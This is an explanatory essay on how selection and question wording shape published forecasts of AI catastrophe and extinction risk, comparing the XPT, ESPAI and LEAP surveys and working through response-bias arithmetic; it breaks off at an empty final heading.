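# Selection effects on who forecasts AI risk and how to correct for them

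## The forecasters, the forecasts and the meaning of selection

Forecasts of AI risk are estimates, usually in percentages, of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause some very large harm by a certain date. One group of forecasters may give an estimate many times higher than another's. Part of the difference may be a selection effect, which is a gap between an estimate and its target caused by who is in the sample. Anyone who uses or produces such an estimate has to judge how large that part is.

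From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had been unusually accurate in earlier, mostly geopolitical, tournaments. The organisers recruited the experts for their knowledge of a subject, regardless of their forecasting skill. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts, although participants could debate throughout the tournament and were rewarded for persuading each other.

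Several explanations fit those two numbers, and more than one could be true. The experts may know things about AI that generalists miss. The superforecasters may be better at judging probabilities, including on subjects they took up late. People who already feared AI may have been more likely to become experts on its risks and to sign up for a tournament about existential risk, in which case some of the 3% reflects who took part. Both groups could also be wrong. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, raised this last possibility in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

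Karger also described a follow-up that bears on the recruitment reading. The institute brought together 22 people, some from a concerned group with forecasts of about 25% and the rest from a sceptical group with forecasts of about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question. By Karger's account, they came to understand each other's arguments well but hardly converged. If that holds more widely, a panel's forecast depends heavily on who joins it, because discussion will not remove their differences.

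### Four kinds of source

Published estimates come from four kinds of source, and each gets its members differently.

Surveys of machine learning researchers recruit from lists of authors. The main survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016 and then yearly from 2022 to 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, in which the organisers wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered.

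Organisers of recruited expert panels start by judging whose opinions are worth having. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, invites highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers, and lets invitees recommend others. The XPT recruited its experts more openly. Its organisers contacted institutions directly but also advertised for volunteers. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* asked those interested to begin by answering some questions about their views on existential risk. The organisers then screened the applicants for expertise.

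Superforecaster panels draw on a list that the company Good Judgment Inc. maintains. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to get on the list, neither of which tests knowledge of AI. Most members finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a 2010s forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public website for geopolitical forecasts.

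Self-selected communities, such as the users of public forecasting sites like Metaculus and the audiences of events, consist of people who choose to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers one such audience, at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was in the 40–60% band. The organisers had adapted their question from one in the 2023 ESPAI, which researchers had answered with a median of 5%. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but the organisers had also changed the wording and offered bands instead of a blank to fill in, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

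### What a forecast states, and why nobody can score these in time

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100% that expresses how strongly a person expects an event. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, but an observer can check many forecasts together. If a forecaster says 3% on a thousand separate questions, about thirty of the events should happen.

Most studies summarize people's forecasts with the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. Unlike the mean, the median isn't affected by how extreme the extreme answers are. On the ESPAI question just mentioned, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. But the median depends on how many people fall on each side of it, so it shifts when people from one side don't take part.

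The median of a group's forecasts usually beats most of the group's members. The usual explanation is that individual errors point in different directions and cancel. Murphy and colleagues note that this argument normally assumes independent, unbiased judgements. When a sample fills up with people who share a leaning, their judgements are no longer unbiased, and adding more such people does not fix that.

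The outcome ordinarily settles a dispute between two groups of forecasters. The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If AI has not killed everyone by 2100, the experts' 3% forecast will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast about 0.00001, a difference of less than a thousandth of a point in the superforecasters' favor. On an everyday question where one group says 60%, the other says 70% and the event occurs, the difference is about eighty times as large.

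Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecast was better, and it is the only outcome that would leave anyone to score them. The chance of surviving is 97% on the experts' estimate and 99.62% on the superforecasters', so survival favours the superforecasters' estimate by a ratio of only 1.027. Someone who began by giving the two estimates equal weight would, after waiting three quarters of a century, give 50.7% to the superforecasters' and 49.3% to the experts'.

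Researchers have looked for quicker tests. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed reciprocal scoring, in which teams of accurate forecasters try to predict the median answer of another such team. This gives feedback within days, but it measures how well people predict careful opinion, so it can't detect errors in that opinion. Another approach is to ask short-run questions alongside the long-run ones and compare forecasters' accuracy on the short-run ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions have now resolved, and accuracy on them had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. In the follow-up with 22 people, the best short-term question the two camps could find would have been expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap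 of roughly 25.

So the outcome will not settle which group to believe while the answer is still useful. How each group formed is therefore one of the few things we can examine.

### Where selection enters

**Self-selection into the field** makes AI experts differ from the people who could have become AI experts, even before anyone sends out a survey. Suppose a researcher named Lena reads a book about the dangers of superintelligent machines at nineteen and, because of it, chooses machine learning for her doctorate. A friend who finds the book silly becomes a structural engineer.

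Selection can push estimates in more than one direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. These researchers might expect powerful AI early but not expect it to do harm. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the arguments about AI safety may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to read them. Only the second explanation is a selection effect, and a survey conducted only once cannot distinguish between those explanations.

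Whether this first step counts as an error depends on the **target population**, meaning the people whose views the estimate should represent. If the target is machine learning researchers, a complete census would include Lena and her reason for being in the field, so this step is not an error. But it is a mistake to treat the field's answer as the answer of neutral judges who know a lot about AI.

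Next, Lena has to be on the **sampling frame**, the list from which the organisers send invitations. If she publishes at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, she is on the ESPAI's list. If she joins a company that doesn't publish its results, she may drop off the list even though she is still an AI researcher. Survey methodologists call this a coverage problem. Organisers can also change the frame during a study. LEAP began with 454 computer scientists and widened its list to 719 to get enough replies. Widening the frame doesn't necessarily change the results. When the ESPAI went from two publication venues to six in 2023, researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones.

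If Lena then ignores the invitation and gives no answers, that is **unit nonresponse**, which is how surveys of this kind lose most people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the ESPAI's methods, 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took the survey. Each invited person has some **response propensity**, the probability that they will take part, which varies for mundane reasons, such as workload or a spam filter, and for more interesting ones. Women, for example, took part in the 2023 survey at about two thirds of the overall rate.

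**Motivated participation** means taking part, or refusing to, because of one's views on the subject. Lena might accept because she thinks the risk is grave and wants the results to reflect that. A colleague might delete the email because he regards the topic as science fiction and does not want to be associated with it. AI Impacts has seen both. A handful of people in AI safety wrote in to check that like-minded colleagues had received invitations, and a few researchers are known to have refused because of their opinions. To limit this, the ESPAI's invitation describes the subject only as the future of AI progress, whereas the XPT's public call named existential risk in its opening lines.

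Even if Lena accepts, she may leave the question about extinction blank, which is **item nonresponse**. This was rare in the 2023 ESPAI, where on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. To keep the survey short, the organisers showed most questions to only a random portion of respondents, which differs from the whole group only by chance. A low number of answers to one question therefore doesn't by itself show that people skipped it.

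Finally, Lena may drop out before the end, which is **attrition**. A 15-minute questionnaire gives her little opportunity to do so, and 95% of those who answered any question in the 2023 ESPAI reached the last page. The XPT required months of work. LEAP plans to send a survey every month for at least three years, so people with a mild interest in AI have many chances to drop out.

For anyone already in the target population, the chance of ending up in the published median is the product of the later steps:

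chance of counting = chance of being on the frame × chance of accepting × chance of answering the question × chance of staying until it comes up

with each chance taken among those who passed the step before. A low product does no harm by itself. If everybody on the list had the same 15% chance of replying, the repliers would be a smaller but fair sample of the list, and their median would be noisier without leaning either way. The estimate leans when the product is higher for people who would give high answers than for people who would give low ones, or the reverse. A response rate alone therefore cannot show whether a survey is biased, though a low one leaves more room for it.

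### Representing a population and getting nearer the truth

A correction for selection can have either of two aims, and people often argue about one while meaning the other.

The first aim is to represent a defined population. Murphy and colleagues explicitly adopt a narrow version of this aim for LEAP. They draw up a frame of the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult, then weight respondents so that the sample matches the frame on observable characteristics. A common method is **raking**, which adjusts the weights repeatedly until the sample matches known totals on several characteristics at once. The weighting reduces precision, and statisticians express the loss as an **effective sample size**, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give an equally precise estimate. The aim is met if the result is close to what all the experts in the frame would have said.

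The second aim is to get closer to the truth about AI, and a survey that achieves the first aim perfectly can still fail at this one. Suppose 1,000 researchers make up a field, and for each of twenty hard exams, 800 of them give a 10% chance that an AI system will pass within a year, while 200 give 90%. One organiser surveys a perfectly representative random sample, everyone replies, and the median is 10%, the same as the field's. Another posts the questions on a forum where the 200 enthusiasts gather and gets a median of 90%. Over the year, AI systems pass eighteen of the twenty exams. The first organiser described the field correctly but forecast the results badly. The second forecast the results well despite misrepresenting the field, but could not have known this in advance. If AI systems had passed only two exams, the forum's median would have been wrong about both the field and the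 results.

Something like the forum's luck, or skill, has occurred in practice. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey and describes its participants, in what it admits is an oversimplification, as junior AI professionals who expect human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and think the consequences might be horrible. That group would be hard to defend as a sample of the AI profession, but its median forecasts on benchmarks of AI research ability were mostly right. This is some reason to listen to such people about next year's benchmarks. It is much weaker support for their views on extinction, because short-run accuracy had little to do with long-run beliefs in the XPT.

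The two aims also require different information. An organiser who wants to represent a population needs to know how many people did not answer, what they were like and, if possible, what they would have said. Getting nearer the truth requires some evidence about which forecasters deserve more trust, which even a complete set of replies does not supply. Grace and colleagues make this point about their own respondents, whom they describe as experts in AI research and not in forecasting it. Better sampling can confirm or correct the claim that machine learning researchers put the risk at 5%, but concluding that the risk is 5% also requires an argument that the researchers are good judges of it.

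## Putting the published estimates on the same question

Two groups may give different numbers because they answered different questions, and this is easier to check than differences between the people in them. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts on the LEAP panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. But surveys define "catastrophe" differently. LEAP requires that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today would be over 800 million deaths. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) describes a survey in which a million deaths would count. With thresholds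 that far apart, the gap between 10% and 0.3% is not evidence that one panel is more pessimistic than the other.

Forecasting questions can differ in their event, their end date, any condition attached and the form of the answer. The table lists these for the main estimates, including some from groups not yet introduced. Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites. The AI safety researchers answered a survey that Rob Bensinger, who worked in the field himself, sent out in 2021. The figures for the public come from a survey that accompanied the XPT. The concerned and sceptical groups are the 22 people the institute brought together after the XPT.

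| Group | Number answering | Date | Event | Horizon | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts | some of the 89 experts | 2022 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | none | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters | up to 80 | 2022 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | none | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | some of the 89 experts | 2022 | extinction from AI | 2100 | none | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters | up to 80 | 2022 | extinction from AI | 2100 | none | 0.38% |
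| ESPAI machine learning researchers | a random part of 2,778 | 2023 | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI | none | none | 5% |
| LEAP experts | panel of 339 at launch | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | none | 5% |
| LEAP experts | same panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% |
| LEAP experts | same panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% |
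| Samotsvety | a small team | 2022 | takeover by misaligned AI | 2100 | no earlier catastrophe halts AI | 25% (team aggregate) |
| AI safety researchers | 44 | 2021 | a far less valuable future because AI did not do what its deployers intended | none | none | 30% |
| Concerned group | about half of 22 | 2023 | existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | none | 20% |
| Sceptical group | about half of 22 | 2023 | existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | none | 0.12% |
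| Public, answering in percentages | – | published 2023 | extinction from any cause | 2100 | none | 5% |
| Public, answering in odds | – | published 2023 | extinction from any cause | 2100 | none | 1 in 15 million |

Very few pairs of rows match on everything but the group.

### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

Sudden extinction also counts as a catastrophe in the XPT, so a consistent forecaster gives catastrophe at least as high a probability as extinction. The XPT's AI experts rated catastrophe four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters rated it between five and six times as likely. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' therefore depends on the event, and is about 5.6 for catastrophe and 7.9 for extinction. Mistakenly comparing the experts' catastrophe figure with the superforecasters' extinction figure would give a ratio of 32.

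Disempowerment, which usually means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, is harder to match across the surveys. If AI systems came to run every government and nobody could remove them, but nobody died, that could count in the ESPAI question but would not count as a catastrophe in LEAP. If someone used AI to design a pathogen that killed a billion people, and civilisation recovered within a century, that would be an AI catastrophe in LEAP but neither extinction nor permanent disempowerment. So although machine learning researchers and LEAP experts both gave a median of 5%, they may not agree on the probability of any particular outcome.

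The ESPAI question covers everything in the XPT's extinction question, adds disempowerment and sets no end date. If its respondents were consistent, their median for extinction by 2100 could be no higher than 5%, and it might be well below the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave. Consistency is a lot to assume, though. The ESPAI also asked a different random group of respondents a narrower question, only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was higher, at 10%. Random assignment rules out selection as the reason, so a change of wording can apparently double the median among people who joined the survey in the same way.

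The other two high estimates concern even broader events. Samotsvety's 25% is for a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), which could happen without killing anyone. Bensinger asked whether the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. Even a long and comfortable future could count if a far better one had been possible.

The work with the concerned and sceptical groups shows most clearly how much estimates depend on the event being forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world's population or its economy stays below a very low level for at least a million years. On that question the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptics'. The organisers also asked about a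 wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, and the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics evidently thought AI could do serious harm, but that the worst outcomes were very unlikely this century.

Comparing the mean from one survey with the median from another can also produce a gap between two groups with identical opinions. In Bensinger's survey, the mean was about 40% and the median about 30%. The ESPAI's mean was likewise well above its median.

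### The LEAP risk forecasts of 2026

The most recent large set of expert forecasts comes from LEAP's ninth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute has also published medians with no scenario attached.

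| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for the two later dates and by more than twelve for 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel attributed the increase to similar causes, saying that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective measures.

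The institute also asked about catastrophes of this size from any cause. With no scenario specified, the experts' median probability of one by 2100 was 10%. Under rapid progress it was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress that share was roughly 30%. The scenario made less difference to forecasts of ordinary harms. Experts expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 to be about 50% higher under rapid progress ($70 billion) than under slow progress ($46 billion).

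It would be easy to misread these figures beside the XPT's. The 10% for rapid progress looks close to the 12% from the XPT's AI experts, and the 2% for slow progress looks almost identical to the superforecasters' 2.13%. Both resemblances are accidental. The XPT forecasters had no scenario to assume, so each of them had to average over every course AI might take, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

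chance of catastrophe = chance of slow progress × risk if slow + chance of moderate progress × risk if moderate + chance of rapid progress × risk if rapid

Each LEAP estimate made under a scenario gives only one of those risks. The LEAP estimate to compare with the XPT's 12% is the 5% made without a scenario.

A reader also can't reliably recover the missing parts of the sum from the medians, because the sum holds for each forecaster separately and can fail for medians. The experts don't necessarily give rapid progress about a three-in-eight chance just because 5% lies three eighths of the way from 2% to 10%. Suppose three experts all think there is no risk unless progress is rapid. The first gives rapid progress a 90% chance and the risk in that case 1%, the second says 10% and 10%, and the third says 50% and 30%. Their overall risks are 0.9%, 1% and 15%, so the median is 1%. Multiplying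 the median chance of rapid progress (50%) by the median risk if it happens (10%) gives 5% instead.

The institute's summary of the wave gives catastrophe medians only for the experts, so it does not show whether the XPT's gap between experts and superforecasters has lasted. The summary does give every group's median for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters' higher estimate does not contradict the XPT, because a person can expect accidents and cyberattacks while doubting that any of them will kill hundreds of millions. But it is evidence against the idea that superforecasters give low probabilities to anything bad about AI.

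In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models a similar catastrophe question. Their median answer was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, well above the LEAP experts' 2% and 5%. Individual answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. LEAP's tenth wave, which ran in June and July, covered benefits such as longer lives and economic growth (see the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

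### A share of people reported as a probability

In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, the institute had asked about the scenarios themselves. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panellists would pick rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

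A share and a probability are different, even when both are percentages. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. The institute had a sensible reason to ask about shares, because there is no obvious way to settle whether "rapid progress" has happened, and the panel's later vote could be used to score the forecasts. But the answers then depend on both what people expect from AI and how well they expect the panel to judge it.

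A critic showed the effect with an example. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will recognise it. If it does not, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the panel will say "rapid" anyway. Her probability that the panel says "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%

If she thinks the panel has a 10% chance of error whether or not progress is rapid, the result is 28%. Both results are above her actual belief of 23% because, when rapid progress is unlikely, the panel is more likely to call progress rapid by mistake than to miss rapid progress.

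That calculation gives the probability of a verdict, but the institute asked for a share of votes. Suppose the forecaster expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. Her best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the squared error, as it was in LEAP, she should give the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities, which is again 36%. If the penalty were the absolute error, she should give the median outcome, 20%. Few people taking a long survey will work this out, and at least one panellist later said he had given his own probability of the scenario.

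Running the example backwards shows that an average answer of 23% is consistent with several different beliefs. If all the experts expected vote shares of 90% and 20%, their average probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. With shares of 90% and 10%, it would be about 16%. If they all ignored the wording and stated a personal probability, it would be 23%. The responses cannot show which of these is closest to the truth.

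The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism. It corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction concerns one question among 18 and does not affect the Wave 9 risk figures, because the institute told respondents which scenario to assume for those. But anyone who uses the 23% as the probability of rapid progress when combining the conditional risks into an overall risk will repeat the error.

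Journalists make the same mistake in the other direction. According to the headline of the International Business Times article, one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but the article's summary says the respondents estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe. Either claim could be true without the other. Opinion polls usually measure only the share of people who hold a view. In The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents warn of a moderate risk, but that is not an estimate of a 67% risk. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% could both call it moderate.

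### Odds or percentages

The format of the answer can affect estimates far more than any difference between groups. As part of the XPT research, the institute asked educated members of the public for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When people completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

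The two versions differed in both the unit and the list of examples, so the results do not show how much each contributed. Either could plausibly have a large effect. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely and has to give a percentage may well write 1 or 5, because 0.00001 does not come to mind. Someone who has just read about lightning may look for a probability suitably lower than the one for lightning.

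Neither median is easy to take as a considered belief. A risk of 1 in 15 million by 2100 is about one in a billion per year, and a species facing that risk indefinitely would expect to last around a billion years. The respondents probably did not mean this. The 5% is less absurd, but if a change of format can remove nearly all of it, it was probably not a firm opinion either. Comparing the public's 5% with the experts' 3% would therefore be a mistake, both because the 5% depends so heavily on the question format and because it covers extinction from all causes, while the 3% covers only extinction from AI.

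The effect was probably smaller in the tournament. Many of the experts had thought about these risks beforehand and had a number in mind, and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities. Both groups could still have been affected, though, because the XPT's organisers gave them background material on AI risk that listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. Experts and superforecasters had the same list, so it can explain the gap between them only if one group relied on it more. It could more easily explain a gap between the XPT and a survey whose respondents saw no list.

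### Gaps that remain

The gap between experts and superforecasters in the XPT remains after all these adjustments, because the two groups forecast the same events over the same period. They also made their forecasts in the same months and under the same rules, and the publications report medians for both.

Part of that gap could still come from different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction forecast, to about 1%, when they assumed that artificial general intelligence or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070. That is still a third of the AI experts' forecast without that assumption, and the experts' forecast would presumably have risen with it too. So the superforecasters doubted the danger of powerful AI as well as its arrival.

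The gap between the concerned and sceptical groups also remains, since both answered the same question. Its size doesn't show how far apart any two professions are, because the organisers chose the participants for their opposing views.

The comparison is rougher for Samotsvety, but some disagreement with the XPT's superforecasters is very likely. If the two groups held the same beliefs, both would put the chance of takeover at 25% and the chance of catastrophe at 2.13%. They would then have to believe that at least about eleven in twelve takeovers would leave more than 90% of humanity alive, which is possible but would be a strange thing for both groups to believe. Bensinger's question differs too much from the others for even this rough check. The ESPAI figure is consistent with researchers being either more or less worried about extinction than the XPT's AI experts.

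A gap also remains between the XPT's AI experts, who gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a 12% chance in 2022, and LEAP's experts, who gave it 5% in 2026. The same institute asked both groups about the same event over the same horizon. Expectations of faster AI progress among the XPT's experts cannot fully explain the gap, because the median among LEAP's experts was only 10% even when they assumed rapid progress by 2030. The other possible explanations are differences in the studies' methods, the four years between them, and who was on each panel.

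## Calculating how far uneven participation can move an estimate

Simple arithmetic can show how much of a gap uneven participation could explain, but it requires a ratio that organisers can hardly ever observe. This ratio, r, is the response rate of people with one opinion divided by the response rate of people with another. If 20% of the concerned researchers on a list respond and 10% of the others do, r is 2. The effect of a given r on an estimate depends on whether the estimate is a share of people, a median or a mean.

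### Shares

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Suppose the figure is 40%, and call these respondents concerned. The odds that a respondent is concerned are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If concerned researchers were r times as likely to respond, the odds in the whole population are smaller by that factor:

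odds in the population = odds in the sample ÷ r

With r = 3, the odds fall to 0.22, so the share is 0.22 ÷ 1.22, or about 18%. An example with 1,000 researchers gives the same answer. If 182 are concerned, and 33% of them respond but only 11% of the other 818 do, there are about 60 concerned respondents and 90 unconcerned ones. The response rate is then 15%, and 40% of the respondents are concerned.

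The example comes from the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism. A commenter called lilly suspected that many researchers who were not worried about AI had never opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied with an estimate that a ratio of 3 would mean a true figure of about 20% instead of 40%. He thought a ratio that large was implausible, and said that even 2 would surprise him. His own guess was about 1.5 in either direction, which would make the true figure roughly 30% or 50%.

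Christiano pointed out that the neutrally worded invitation gave people little reason to let their views on risk affect whether they responded. The largest differences he knew of between demographic groups, such as academia and industry, were only about 1.5. Lilly answered that a 15% response rate leaves serious bias possible, and that the minimum at leading medical journals is 60%. A computer science professor had also told lilly that the survey's results did not match colleagues' level of concern. Neither Christiano nor lilly had a measurement of r.

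A difference in response rates between demographic groups produces a smaller difference between people with different opinions, which strengthens Christiano's comparison with such groups. Suppose half the field works in academia, where 50% are concerned, and half in industry, where 30% are. If academics respond 1.5 times as often as industry researchers, concerned researchers respond only 1.09 times as often as unconcerned ones, and the survey finds 42% concerned instead of 40%. For concerned researchers to respond 2 or 3 times as often, people would have to react to the subject itself, or to something closely tied to their views on it.

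Elections help show which ratios occur in practice, because the votes later reveal the preferences of the whole population. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) compared a survey of 60,000 American adults with the 2024 presidential result. The pollster had matched respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race, yet the unweighted answers underestimated Donald Trump's vote. Among respondents with a confirmed vote, the typical error across states was 12 percentage points. In an evenly split state, a 12-point underestimate means that other voters were about 1.6 times as likely as Trump voters to be in the sample. So a ratio near Christiano's guess can arise even in a matched sample.

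### Medians

Suppose people whose answers are above the population median are r times as likely to respond as people whose answers are below it. The two halves are the same size, so the sample has r respondents from the upper half for each one from the lower half. The lower half therefore supplies a fraction 1/(1 + r) of the sample, and the population median lies that fraction of the way up the ranked answers. This is the sample's 33rd percentile when r = 2 and its 25th when r = 3.

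| r | True share if the survey finds 40% | Where the population median lies in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 50% | 60th percentile |
| 1 | 40% | 50th percentile |
| 1.5 | 31% | 40th percentile |
| 2 | 25% | 33rd percentile |
| 3 | 18% | 25th percentile |

On the ESPAI's main extinction question, the median answer was 5% and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Grace and colleagues give only the width of that range, but a range of 1% to 20% would fit. With that range, if people in the upper half of the population were three times as likely to respond as those in the lower half (r = 3), the population median would be about 1%. If people in the lower half were three times as likely to respond, it would be about 20%.

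Because people favour round numbers, a small change in who responds can also make a median jump. On the same question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. If such people were 11% less likely to respond than everyone else, half the population would give 10% or more, and the true median would be about 10%, twice the published one. The ESPAI also asked how good or bad advanced AI would be in the long run. The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but it is less sensitive to who responds, because 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%. The population median would be below 5% only if people who would give 5% or more were at least 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest. It would reach 10% only if people who would give less than 10% were at least 1.6 times as likely to respond as the rest.

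A small minority with extreme views who are especially willing to respond can distort a mean much more than a median, because the median ignores how extreme an answer is. Suppose that, of 1,000 researchers, 30 put the risk at 90% and the other 970 are spread evenly between 0 and 10%. The mean is 7.6% and the median is 5.2%. If half of the 30 respond but only a tenth of the rest do, the sample consists of 15 alarmed people and 97 others. The mean more than doubles, to 16.4%, while the median rises only to 5.8%. The median is vulnerable when many moderately worried people are a little more willing to respond than moderately unworried ones.

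### Means

For means there is an exact formula, which the statistician Xiao-Li Meng set out. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that

error of the sample mean = correlation × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation

The correlation is between whether people respond and what they forecast, across the whole population. It is positive if people with higher forecasts are more likely to respond. The term f is the fraction of the population that responds, and the standard deviation measures how widely people's forecasts differ.

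To derive the formula, let R be 1 for each person who responds and 0 for everyone else, and let G be a person's forecast. The sample mean is the population average of R × G divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population mean of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the square root in the formula. The result holds however people came to respond, but it assumes they reported their real opinions.

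If the correlation is 0.05, the response rate is 15% and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the error is 0.05 × 2.38 × 20, or about 2.4 points. At a response rate of 7%, the error is about 3.6 points. A standard deviation of 20 points is realistic, if slightly low, since the ESPAI's extinction questions had standard deviations between 22 and 26.

It is harder to judge whether 0.05 is a realistic correlation. If an opinion splits a population in half, a correlation of 0.05 at a 15% response rate means that 16.8% of one side respond and 13.2% of the other, a ratio r of 1.27. At a 7% response rate, the same correlation requires an r of 1.45. The error is larger at 7% because holding the correlation fixed assumes a larger relative gap between the two sides' response rates. If r stayed at 1.27, the correlation would fall to 0.033 and the error would be 2.4 points at either response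 rate. A lower response rate increases the error only if the people who still respond are also less typical, which may well happen, since enthusiasts are probably the last to stop answering.

For the same reason, a correlation from one survey can't be used in the formula for another without adjustment. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Trump in 2016, and Chooi found −0.003 for 2024, when fewer than one voter in a thousand took part in the survey. In a survey with a 15% response rate, an equally strong lean would produce a correlation of about 0.10, and an error of almost 5 points in a mean forecast. Putting 0.003 into the calculation above would give an error of only 0.14 points.

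The value of f should be the response rate at the step where opinions could affect who takes part. Only 1,321 people, about 7% of those invited, answered the ESPAI's main extinction question, but they were a random subset of the respondents, so f is still the survey's 15% response rate.

### Why a larger sample does not help

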